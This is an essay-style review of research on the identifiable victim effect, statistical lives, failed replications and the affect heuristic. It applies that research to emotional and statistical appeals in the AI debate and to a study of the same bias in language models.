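# Identifiable Victims and Emotional Appeals in the AI Debate

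## Named victims, statistical lives and the two sides of the AI debate

The identifiable victim effect is the proposed tendency of people to give more help or concern to a particular person in danger than to statistical victims in equal need. Economists have discussed it since the 1960s, and researchers began testing its causes experimentally in the 1990s. It is relevant to the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because people who disagree about AI often argue from lives lost or saved, citing people with names and photographs in some cases and statistical estimates in others.

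Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* quotes a letter to the leaders of two Senate committees, in which parents who say that chatbots harmed their children asked Congress for strict limits on chatbots for minors. "For us, this issue is not abstract," they wrote. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, reported an opposing appeal from Andreessen, a venture capitalist, who wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Unlike the parents' children, the people Andreessen had in mind cannot be named, because they are those who would have been saved by technology that was never developed.

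### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identifiable victims from statistical ones in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with his example. If people learn that a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas, they send so many coins that the post office is "swamped with nickels and dimes". If they hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount, hardly anyone weeps or gets out a checkbook.

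The details of the story favor spending on the hospitals, because the operation would extend the girl's life only until Christmas, while a better hospital might give other patients decades. Schelling put no figure on the hospital deaths, but in a large population even a rise in the death rate too small to notice can mean many deaths. Jenni and Loewenstein add a real case from 1987, when eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well and her family received more than $700,000 in donations. They estimated that similar resources spent on preventive care for children could have saved hundreds of lives, at a cost of at most a few thousand dollars each.

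Schelling wanted to help governments decide how much to spend on safety. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traced that problem to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that designed a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union for the US Air Force around 1950. RAND's analysts gave no weight to the lives of the aircrews, and their calculations favored large numbers of cheap, vulnerable bombers. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to ask how anyone could weigh lives against dollars. Schelling asked what a lower probability of death is worth, leaving aside the worth of a known person's life, which he thought too large a moral question for an economist. He then asked, "Worth to whom?" and answered that it was to the people who may die.

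Banzhaf illustrates the idea with a city of one million people where cleaner air cuts each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The expected number of deaths prevented is 1,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 2. If each resident would pay $20 for this, the city would pay $20 million for two lives, or $10 million for each *statistical life*. A statistical life is a death expected or prevented among many people, where nobody can say whose it is. If the estimate is right, the cleaner air saves about two residents, who never learn that it saved them.

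The difference between a slight risk to everyone and someone's death has troubled critics of the method for decades. Banzhaf cites Linnerooth's 1982 discussion of the worry that a government that puts too low a price on small risks is in effect "murdering statistical lives". Andreessen also used the word "murder" some forty years later.

### Identified, single and vivid

Schelling's girl differs from the hospital patients in several ways. She is a particular girl, she is one person rather than many, and the reader knows the color of her hair. People often use the phrase "identifiable victim" to cover all of these properties, but each can occur without the others.

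A victim is *identified* when who they are is already settled, whether or not anyone knows more about them. Small and Loewenstein (2003) designed a test around this property in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. They gave people in Pittsburgh a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity that briefly described four families in need of a home. In one version, the charity had already chosen which family would get the house but didn't tell readers which one. In the other, it had not yet chosen. Only the family in the first version is therefore identified, although a donor knows equally little about who will get the house in either case.

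A victim can therefore be identified without being named. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes an American freelancer who got a correct diagnosis with the help of the company's chatbot, Claude, after more than nine years of wrong ones. The freelancer is an identified person even though the company removed the name.

A victim is *single* when there is only one. In *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked some students in Jerusalem to help one sick child and others to help a group of eight. The sum needed was the same in both cases, 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000 at the time). Some of the students who read about the group saw all eight names and a group portrait, which made the children as particular as any one child could be, though not single.

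A victim is *vivid* when details make that person easy to picture. Jenni and Loewenstein wrote two accounts of a road accident whose victim needed a helicopter rescue. One account mentions only "a person", and the other describes a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Each account has one identified victim, so only the description differs.

Researchers use "identified" in different ways. Kogut and Ritov call a child "identified" when readers learn the child's age, name or face. Small and Loewenstein would count those details as extra information about a victim whose identity is already settled. Their narrower usage is more helpful for sorting arguments because it treats names and photographs as vividness, which a campaigner can vary separately from whether the victim's identity is settled.

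Jenni and Loewenstein point out further differences that usually accompany identification. An identified victim is usually certain to die unless somebody acts, whereas a statistical death is only probable. The group at risk is also smaller when the victims are identified. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 among the millions who fly, but once a plane has gone down they are 120 out of the 120 on board. People also judge a statistical risk *ex ante*, before anything has happened, but usually judge an identified case *ex post*, when the harm or exposure has already occurred and there may be somebody to blame. This last difference matters a good deal for AI, where a bereaved family can point to a company and its product.

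### Appeals in both directions

Schelling's distinction applies both to harm that AI does and to harm that it prevents. Adam Raine, whose family was among those behind the letter to the Senate, died by suicide at 16. His parents say that an AI chatbot guided him to the decision, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. Companies have also named individuals. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lauren Bannon, who followed the chatbot's suggestion to have a thyroid test, after which scans and a biopsy revealed cancer.

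Both sides also make statistical appeals. Andreessen makes one in favor of AI. On the other side, *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, as saying he had met nobody in AI labs who thought training a next-generation model carried less than a 1% risk "of blowing up the planet".

| | Identified person | Statistical lives |
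|---|---|---|
| **Harm by AI** | Adam Raine, whose parents say a chatbot guided him to suicide (CBS News) | Everyone alive, at a risk of 1% or more from a next-generation model (Tallinn, on PauseAI's page) |
| **Rescue by AI** | Lauren Bannon, whose cancer came to light after a chatbot suggested a test (OpenAI) | Patients whom future AI would save and delay would let die (Andreessen, in Jones) |

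Both sides of the AI debate cite named victims and statistical lives, which is not true of every political dispute. Jenni and Loewenstein describe the dispute over the North American Free Trade Agreement, in which opponents could point to workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could cite only an estimate of the extra jobs it would create. The AI debate looks more like another of their examples, the argument over life sentences for third offenses, in which supporters spoke of victims of violent crime and opponents spoke of fairly harmless offenders who faced life in prison.

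These cases fit Schelling's example less closely than the table suggests. His girl was still alive, and the donations were meant for her. No law can now help Adam Raine, and Lauren Bannon has already had her treatment. Their stories support requests on behalf of other people, most of them unknown, such as the children who would be covered by the GUARD Act, a Senate bill to ban chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18. Appeals about an identified person are therefore often requests to protect statistical lives. Findings from experiments on donations to a victim who still needs help may not apply to such requests.

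Extinction is also an awkward case. A one percent chance of killing all of the world's roughly eight billion people gives 80 million expected deaths, by the same multiplication that gives two for the city with cleaner air. The city can expect about two fewer deaths, but the catastrophe in Tallinn's warning would either kill everyone or not happen, so 80 million is not one of the possible death tolls. The only uncertainty is whether there will be victims, since they would include everyone.

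Many members of the public hold both of the views in the two rows, so the rows don't represent two separate populations. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described a debate that often splits into people who want to pause or restrict AI and optimists who oppose limits. That split may accurately describe the people who write manifestos. But when Pew Research Center asked US adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 37% were equally concerned and excited. Another 52% were more concerned than excited, which doesn't rule out some excitement, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

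Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025 and similarly concluded that hope and alarm coexisted within each person more than they divided people into camps. One Israeli lawyer, for example, saves time by having AI review contracts but fears losing the ability to read them without help. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so they are a poor guide to the general public. But in a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that people differed largely in how strongly they held their views.

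Some writers put both rows into one calculation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far beyond human ability to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He finds in his models that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. A reader can reject this conclusion and still accept that the method counts deaths from both haste and delay. A critic writing in Fortune (2023) complained that Andreessen's manifesto ignored "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end". The "two sides" are therefore best understood as two directions of appeal, and one person can feel both at once. The requests do not always conflict either, since a ban on chatbots for minors need not slow the search for a cancer drug.

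### Feeling and soundness

An argument that stirs strong feeling can still be sound, because soundness depends only on whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. If the Raines are right about what happened to their son, then a chatbot on the market could do this and its safeguards failed at least once, which is a good reason to look for the fault. Their account does not show how many other children are in danger. Estimating that requires a base rate, meaning how often such deaths happen among all the young people who use chatbots. Similarly, Bannon's story is evidence that a chatbot's suggestion can lead to a useful test, but it does not show how many users seek needless tests or what her doctors would have found without the suggestion.

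Emotion can even help people reason by drawing their attention to a problem. Kogut and Ritov accept that it may direct attention to high-priority events, but they worry that it responds to the wrong things, since vividness greatly influences feelings without necessarily reflecting how severe a problem is, while probability often has no influence. If so, emotion is useful for noticing a problem but is a poor way to judge how severe or likely it is.

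Emotional appeals also appear outside the left-hand column of the table. "Murder" is an emotional word for a statistical claim. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the views of his post at over 110 million. Views measure attention rather than agreement, but the figure suggests that a claim can stir the public without a named victim. The odds of catastrophe that alarmed so many readers, 10% or 20% and sometimes far higher, are also less well founded than their numerical form suggests. They are individual researchers' judgments, with no record of past cases to calculate them from.

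Whether all such appeals move people, and by how much, is a separate question from whether they mislead people about how often AI harms or saves. An appeal could move people a great deal and still leave them better informed than before they heard the story or slogan. On the first question, Small and Loewenstein, who believed in the identifiable victim effect, admitted that it had proven difficult to demonstrate.

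Even people who agree on every fact could disagree about whether a known person's life has a stronger claim than a statistical one. Jenni and Loewenstein found scholars divided on this. MacLean argued that heroic rescues defy economic sense, while Gibbard argued that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. Jenni and Loewenstein thought the answer depends partly on what causes the preference for identifiable victims. If people favor a victim only because they have seen more of that victim on television, a policy based on their preference would distribute help according to media coverage.

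## Experiments on whether people help a named victim more than a number

Schelling did not test his story about the girl and the hospitals. Researchers who did test it mostly asked people for small sums of money, and by the mid-2000s their results seemed to show that people help a named victim more than a number. Much larger studies in 2024 failed to find this effect, and a reanalysis of the older research found that the effect's average size was close to zero.

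### Which difference matters

Jenni and Loewenstein tested whether vividness, certainty, timing or the share of the group at risk explains the preference for identified victims, using a pair of scenarios for each possible explanation. Both scenarios in a pair had the same number of lives at stake. The study had 127 participants in Pittsburgh and near Boston. Of these, 86 rated the scenarios one at a time, scattered among other questions, and 41 compared the scenarios in each pair side by side.

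Only the share of the at-risk group that would be saved made a clear difference. One program would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads each year, and another would save all 25 who die each year at a single highway interchange. Among people who rated the programs separately, 44 rated the interchange program higher and 13 rated the national program higher. When people compared the programs side by side, 21 favored the interchange program and 3 favored the national one, so the preference held even when people could see that both programs would save the same number of lives.

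Describing the young secretary in the road accident did not make people rate her rescue as more important. Eight people rated it above the anonymous victim's, 13 did the reverse and 64 rated the two equally. People gave more weight to certain deaths than to probable ones when they rated them separately, but not reliably when they compared them directly. Timing had the opposite effect to the one expected, with 24 people thinking it more important to find a camper before a pesticide reached them and 12 thinking it more important to find somebody already exposed.

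Kogut and Ritov later suggested why the secretary had fared poorly. Every respondent judged several victims in quick succession, and people may treat a series of victims much like a group, for which personal details seem to matter little. The respondents also only rated importance and did not have to pay for a rescue.

### Donations to a victim already chosen

Small and Loewenstein doubted that the share of the group at risk fully explained why people help identified victims more, so they designed two experiments that held it constant. In the laboratory experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, then drew cards to determine which half of them would keep the tokens. Those who kept their tokens could give some to a student who had lost theirs. Some givers drew the recipient's number just before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterward.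 Nobody learned whose number it was. Givers who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterward.

The Habitat for Humanity letter produced a smaller gap in the same direction. People who had just earned $5 for a survey gave an average of $2.93 of it when the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when it had not. In the first group 69.5% gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second.

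These experiments isolate identification better than any other donation experiments, but their results are not very secure. The gap in the Habitat study was only just statistically significant, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. In the laboratory, the researchers assigned whole sessions of students to one version or the other, so the 76 participants provide weaker evidence than if each had been assigned separately. The reason for the gap also remained unclear. When Small and Loewenstein showed the letter to 42 other students and asked how sympathetic and how responsible they felt, the students gave similar answers for both versions.

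Kogut and Ritov asked 247 students to pledge money toward a life-saving drug for either one sick child or a group of eight, and varied how much they told the students about the children. Students pledged an average of 47 shekels for a single child with no details, and 84 when they were given the child's age, name and photograph. For the group of eight, the same details made almost no difference, with averages of 44 and 43 shekels. A name without a photograph did not produce a statistically significant difference.

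A second study of 112 students had similar results and added ratings of emotion. Students felt more worried, upset and sad about the single child when they saw the child's picture, but pictures made no such difference for the group. Both studies asked only for hypothetical pledges. In a third, 78 students could give away real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned, and they gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one child and 3.22 to the group of eight. All of them saw photographs, so this study compares one child with several and does not test whether people give more to an identified child than to an unidentified one.

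### Teaching people about the effect

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether people who favor identified victims without meaning to would correct this if told about it. On a university campus in Pennsylvania, they paid 121 people $5 in one-dollar bills for a survey about technology, then handed each a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Others had a photograph and a short description of one little girl. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

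Half of the participants had first read a brief lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with Jessica McClure in her well as the example. After the lesson, the average gift to the girl was only $1.36. The average gift in response to the statistics was $1.26, about the same as without the lesson. The lesson made people more consistent only by reducing what they gave to the girl.

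Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were expected to give the girl less. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 99 people and two wordings of the lesson, one about reacting "more" to specific people and one about reacting "less" to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference to how much people gave.

They also tried two methods that involved no lesson. In one, 159 people read about the girl, the statistics or both. Those who read only about the girl gave an average of $2.38, those who read only the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. In the other, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave the girl $1.19 and those who had described their feelings gave her $2.34, while gifts to the statistical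 victims stayed near $1.50 in both groups.

Small and colleagues wrote that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness." They proposed that deliberate thought can suppress sympathy for an identified victim but cannot create it for statistical ones. Their measurements only partly support this. People who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although feelings and donations were more closely related among those who read about the girl and had no lesson.

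They thought the error lay in treating equal lives differently, not in giving as much as $2.83, since there is no correct amount to give a charity. Raising the gifts to statistical victims would therefore correct the error as well as lowering the gifts to single victims. They also thought that favoring single victims might be acceptable, though not ideal, if people would otherwise give little or nothing. These results would matter for the AI debate if they held up, because they suggest that a journalist who adds a base rate to a story about a bereaved family could reduce readers' concern for that family without increasing it for anybody else.

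### How the effect shrank

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016), a meta-analysis that combined 41 results, found an effect of r = 0.05, which Lee and Feeley called significant yet modest. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim and in studies with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty, a victim who was little to blame and a request for money. Few of the people whose stories appear in arguments about AI fit that description.

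The correlation r runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in giving associated with the kind of victim people read about, so an r of 0.05 corresponds to 0.25 percent of the variation. Researchers also use d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. With two groups of equal size, d is roughly twice r when r is small. Individual gifts in the first study by Small and colleagues had a spread of about $2, which makes it possible to convert each estimate into dollars.

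| Estimate | r | d | Gap in gifts, out of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and colleagues, first study, without the lesson | about 0.38 | about 0.83 | $1.66 |
| Lee and Feeley, average of 41 results | 0.05 | 0.10 | about 20 cents |
| Reanalysis of Lee and Feeley's studies in 2024 | 0.002 | 0.004 | less than 1 cent |

An effect of 20 cents is also hard to detect. A researcher would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of finding it, but the groups in that first study had about 30 each. A study that small will usually miss an effect of this size, and any statistically significant gap it does find will be far larger than the true effect.

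If journals prefer positive results, small studies that happen to find a big gap get published, others don't, and the published average ends up too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's studies with methods that allow for this publication bias. They found moderate evidence of it, and their corrected estimate of the effect was r = 0.002, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.004. The data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

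Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing, but the three studies in the meta-analysis with the most statistical power all found effects of almost zero without any correction, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). One of them had 12,802 participants and an r of 0.004. These studies probably dominate the corrected average, so that average is a better guide to what happens in large samples than to what might happen in an unusually moving case.

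Maier and colleagues also repeated the Save the Children experiment with hypothetical donations. The kind of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%, compared with about 6% in the original study. The replication rules out an effect close to the original size, but it doesn't quite rule out Lee and Feeley's average, which amounts to 0.25%, so the case against even a very small effect depends on the reanalysis. These results also cast doubt on the lesson about bias, which has nothing to correct if people already treat the girl and the statistics alike.

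Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. The participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and the original photographs, and learned that $500,000 would pay for the drug. They then imagined having just earned $5 and chose how much of it to give. On average they chose around $3, whether they read about one child or eight and whether or not they saw a face. Distress and sympathy didn't follow the original pattern either.

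### Whether the replications were fair tests

People may behave differently when the money is real. This objection has some force against Maier and colleagues, who used hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues let people keep whatever they didn't donate. Hypothetical donations could hide a difference that appears when people give up real money. But the objection doesn't explain why Majumder and colleagues failed to replicate Kogut and Ritov's study, because Kogut and Ritov also used hypothetical pledges and found a strong effect.

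The participants were different too. Kogut and Ritov studied Israeli undergraduates, while the replication used Americans, with an average age of about 40, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Two findings count against the idea that such people click through charity appeals without feeling much. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) recruited 1,403 Americans from the same website and found several other biases in giving, including favoring one's own group (d = 0.52) and disliking charities that seemed wasteful (d = 0.70). Majumder and colleagues' participants also offered less to identified children when the children were Russian than when they were American. The gap was small (d = 0.24), but it shows that the experiment could detect a difference between victims.

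A better objection is that the replication limited offers to $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum. Some people who would have given more to an identified child therefore could not show it. In one version of the replication, about 36% of participants offered the full $5. Majumder and colleagues accept that the limit may have made their test less sensitive. But it seems unlikely to have hidden the whole effect, because most people offered less than $5 and could have gone higher.

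Neither replication repeated the experiments with victims who were merely chosen. Small and Loewenstein's result could therefore be real even if names and photographs have no effect, and it came from people giving away actual money. But it rests on two fairly small studies with results close to the threshold of statistical significance. The other experiments from that period fared poorly when repeated, which is a reason to doubt this result until somebody repeats it on a large scale.

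*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reports a series of experiments designed to make the victims more moving than in earlier work, some of which asked people to picture the child. Three found that identifying the child made no difference to how much people were willing to donate. In a fourth, people read either a general description of a hospital's work or a letter from parents to their child who had died of cancer, and those who read the letter offered less. Yet identification affected emotion in every experiment that measured it, so people can evidently be moved by a victim without offering more money.

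That distinction matters for AI, where appeals seldom ask for donations. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories with identifiable victims did raise concern about AI. But the donation research does undermine the common assumption that a name and a photograph will reliably get people to give. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists Maier and colleagues' study as the only attempt to replicate that paper and records it as a failure. The atlas also lists one failed attempt to replicate Kogut and Ritov, and no replications yet of the two 2024 studies.

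### Compassion fade

Compassion fade is the proposed decline in feeling and help per person as the number of victims grows. Some psychologists think it begins with the second victim. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) describes a 2014 finding by Västfjäll and colleagues that people reported less positive feeling about helping when the number of children in danger rose from one to two and then to eight. Activity in a muscle used in smiling also fell.

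Whether compassion fade has survived the replications depends on how strongly it is defined. Kogut and Ritov's real-money study suggested that a group can get less in total than one child does. Majumder and colleagues found no sign of this in their study with hypothetical money, where eight children drew about as much as one. But equal totals still mean a steep decline per person. A $3 offer is $3 for a single child and about 38 cents for each of eight, although in the study's story $500,000 would save either the one child or all eight.

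Scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a benefit almost the same however many people it reaches, also predicts equal totals. Majumder and colleagues therefore point out that their result may still show something odd about how people decide. The participants' behavior is partly understandable, because each of them saw only one version of the story and had at most $5 to give. A person who reads about eight children has no reason to ask what they would have given to one. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports significant compassion fade in an experiment that varied the size of the group, although the experiments on identification in the same series did not find more giving to an identified child.

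The finding that people give too little weight to numbers has held up better than the finding that they help a named person more. In the AI debate, this suggests that a warning about a million deaths won't seem a thousand times as serious as a warning about a thousand, and that the same is true of claims about lives saved. It gives neither side a reason to think that one well-chosen person's story would persuade people more than the number would.

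### The same test on language models

Raiyan also tested the charity appeal on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because organizations increasingly use them to assess grants and sort people in need. In March and April 2026, 16 models from nine companies gave 51,955 usable answers across ten experiments. In the basic experiment, a model read about either millions of people short of food or one victim with a name, an age, a place and a short life story. It then chose how many whole dollars of an imaginary $5 to give, and rated its distress and sympathy on a scale designed for humans.

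Identified victims received $4.06 on average and statistical victims $3.79, an effect size of d = 0.22. The effect varied greatly between models, including some from the same company.

| Model | Identified victim | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
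| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the identified victim, and two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, gave significantly more to the statistical victims. The other six showed no reliable difference, in some cases because they nearly always gave the full $5. A model's answers vary much less than people's do, so even a large effect size (d) can reflect a modest difference in dollars. Kimi's d is almost twice that of the first study by Small and colleagues, but its difference in dollars is smaller.

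Raiyan attributes much of the effect to the later training that turns a system that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The evidence is one pair of models, the larger LLaMA 3 from Meta before and after that training, for which d rose from 0.47 to 1.38. The smaller LLaMA 3 pair cannot confirm this, because the trained version always gave $5 and the untrained one often failed to answer in a usable form. Raiyan also concedes that such pairs can differ in other ways, and calls the comparison suggestive.

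Asking the models to reason step by step strengthened their preference for the named victim, raising d from 0.15 to 0.41. In contrast, Small and colleagues had reported that the preference weakened in people who did arithmetic first. Only an instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar reliably removed the models' preference, which is not surprising, since that instruction more or less gives the model the conclusion.

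The paper is less reliable on people than in its data on models. In the abstract, Raiyan calls the identifiable victim effect "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology", but later acknowledges the failed replication by Maier and colleagues and the signs of publication bias. Raiyan also reports that the models' average effect is about twice the human one, using Lee and Feeley's human figure of d = 0.10. If the corrected estimate of about 0.004 is right, people barely have this preference, and the models' average effect is far more than twice the human one.

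Models could have learned to favor a named victim from what people write. Charity appeals often feature a single named child, and Raiyan notes that such stories are common in the text on which models train. Some of the test material also uses Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who appeared in the original Save the Children letters. A model trained on accounts of that experiment may simply reproduce the published results.

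## Experiments on how feeling and moral framing change judgments of risk and benefit

People who make appeals about AI ask for donations less often than for judgments about how dangerous AI is, how much good it does and whether governments should restrict it. Psychologists have studied such judgments about older technologies since the 1970s and have repeatedly found that the riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they think it is. For example, people tend to rate cigarettes and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics the other way round.

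The pattern is puzzling because risk and benefit are different and probably rise together in reality. Societies put up with dangerous activities that bring great benefits, but tend to ban those that are both dangerous and useless.

### The affect heuristic

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge how risky or beneficial a thing is by how good or bad it feels, a mental shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, describe "affect" as a sense of goodness or badness, which arises quickly and may be unconscious.

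In the proposed process, experience attaches good and bad feelings to a person's idea of, say, nuclear power. Judging how risky nuclear power is is hard, so the person relies on their overall feeling about it instead of going through the evidence. They judge its benefits from the same feeling. A bad feeling leads them to rate the risk high and the benefit low, and a good feeling has the opposite effect. News about only the risk or only the benefit should therefore change both ratings, because it changes the feeling behind them.

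Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people rate activities they like as both safer and more useful. Feeling might explain this pattern, but people asked to rate a risk might instead be weighing it against the benefits and reporting the net result. Finucane and colleagues designed two experiments to separate these explanations.

In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown, and the others could take as long as they liked. Time pressure leaves less room for careful weighing, so any link between risk and benefit ratings that depends on feeling should become stronger. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and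 −0.12 without it.

This evidence is fairly weak. When the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, and the gap fell just short of statistical significance. The clock did not hurry the students much either. They took about 4.4 seconds per rating with it and 5.5 without it.

The second experiment tested whether information about a technology's risks changes judgments of its benefits, and vice versa. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each and then rated them again. Each student read only one kind of text, describing high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, without mentioning benefits. After students read it, their average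 rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual answers followed the predicted pattern less closely than the averages did. A text moved the rating it was about in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in fewer than one reading in four.

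Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

| What the text described | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
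| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the prediction. In the fourth, people who read that a technology was of little use rated it as less useful but not as more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may stir feelings more easily than benefits do, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. They also report correlations of −0.87 and −0.84 between changes in risk and benefit ratings, but these are based on 12 group results in each country and greatly overstate how closely one person's ratings move together.

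The replication makes it fairly certain that information about risk changes judgments of benefit. It is less clear that feeling is the cause, because neither team showed that the texts changed judgments by changing people's feelings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Thinking habits also seem to matter. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found that the strength of the link between judged risk and judged benefit varied with people's tendency to reflect on their answers.

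These experiments measure individuals' judgments minutes after they read one short text. Voters and legislators have longer to think and usually hear opposing arguments. They also decide on particular rules, such as whether a nuclear plant needs an inspector, and someone can rate nuclear power as slightly less beneficial without changing their mind about such a rule.

### What the heuristic predicts for AI

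If people judge AI as they judge nuclear power, a story about a patient whom AI saved should make AI seem less dangerous, and a story about a death linked to AI should make it seem less useful, even though neither story shows how often AI harms or helps people. The replication suggests that the second effect would be larger, because its texts about high risk changed benefit ratings by about 1.0 point, while its texts about high benefit changed risk ratings by about 0.6. It also suggests that critics who merely call AI overrated will not make people more afraid of it. These predictions are rough, because the texts described technologies in general rather than one person's experience.

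Surveys find the same inverse link for AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.52 between perceived risk and perceived benefit across statements about what AI might do. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports an inverse link among AI experts and the public. In both groups, perceived benefits influenced the overall judgment of AI more than perceived risks did. These correlations cannot show that feeling carries over from one judgment to the other, because some uses of AI may actually be both safer and more useful than others.

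The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit is also far from complete. *Beyond Risk Reduction* cites growing evidence that people often see AI as high in both risk and benefit. This fits the Pew survey in which 37% of Americans were equally concerned and excited.

Researchers have only partly tested the causal prediction for AI. In *Does integral affect influence intentions to use artificial intelligence*, Tong and Sopory (2019) gave 273 people messages about the risks or benefits of an AI system that screens for skin cancer. People who read that the risks were uncertain felt worse about the system and rated its benefits lower than people who read that the risks were low. The risk messages affected people's intentions to use the system through these perceptions, but the benefit messages did not.

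Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar asymmetry among 2,142 Americans. Reading about AI's energy use made people more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on humanity. A text about how AI saves energy did not clearly change that belief, but it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. The difference may come from the topics, since the negative text was about AI broadly and the positive one was mostly about efficient buildings.

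Both experiments used general statements about AI. A direct test would give people a story about one rescue or one death and then ask them to rate both the risks and benefits of AI. Neither study did this, so the prediction about individual cases is still based mainly on research into other technologies.

### Neglect of probability and of numbers

Strong feelings might also make people pay less attention to how likely an outcome is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this *probability neglect* in a 2002 article of that title. He argued that people who feel intense fear focus on the bad outcome itself and may demand that governments act against very unlikely dangers.

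Sunstein drew on an experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), which asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. For losing $20, the typical answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. People would therefore pay seven times as much to avoid a small chance of the shock as a small chance of the loss, but much less to avoid a near-certain shock than a near-certain loss.

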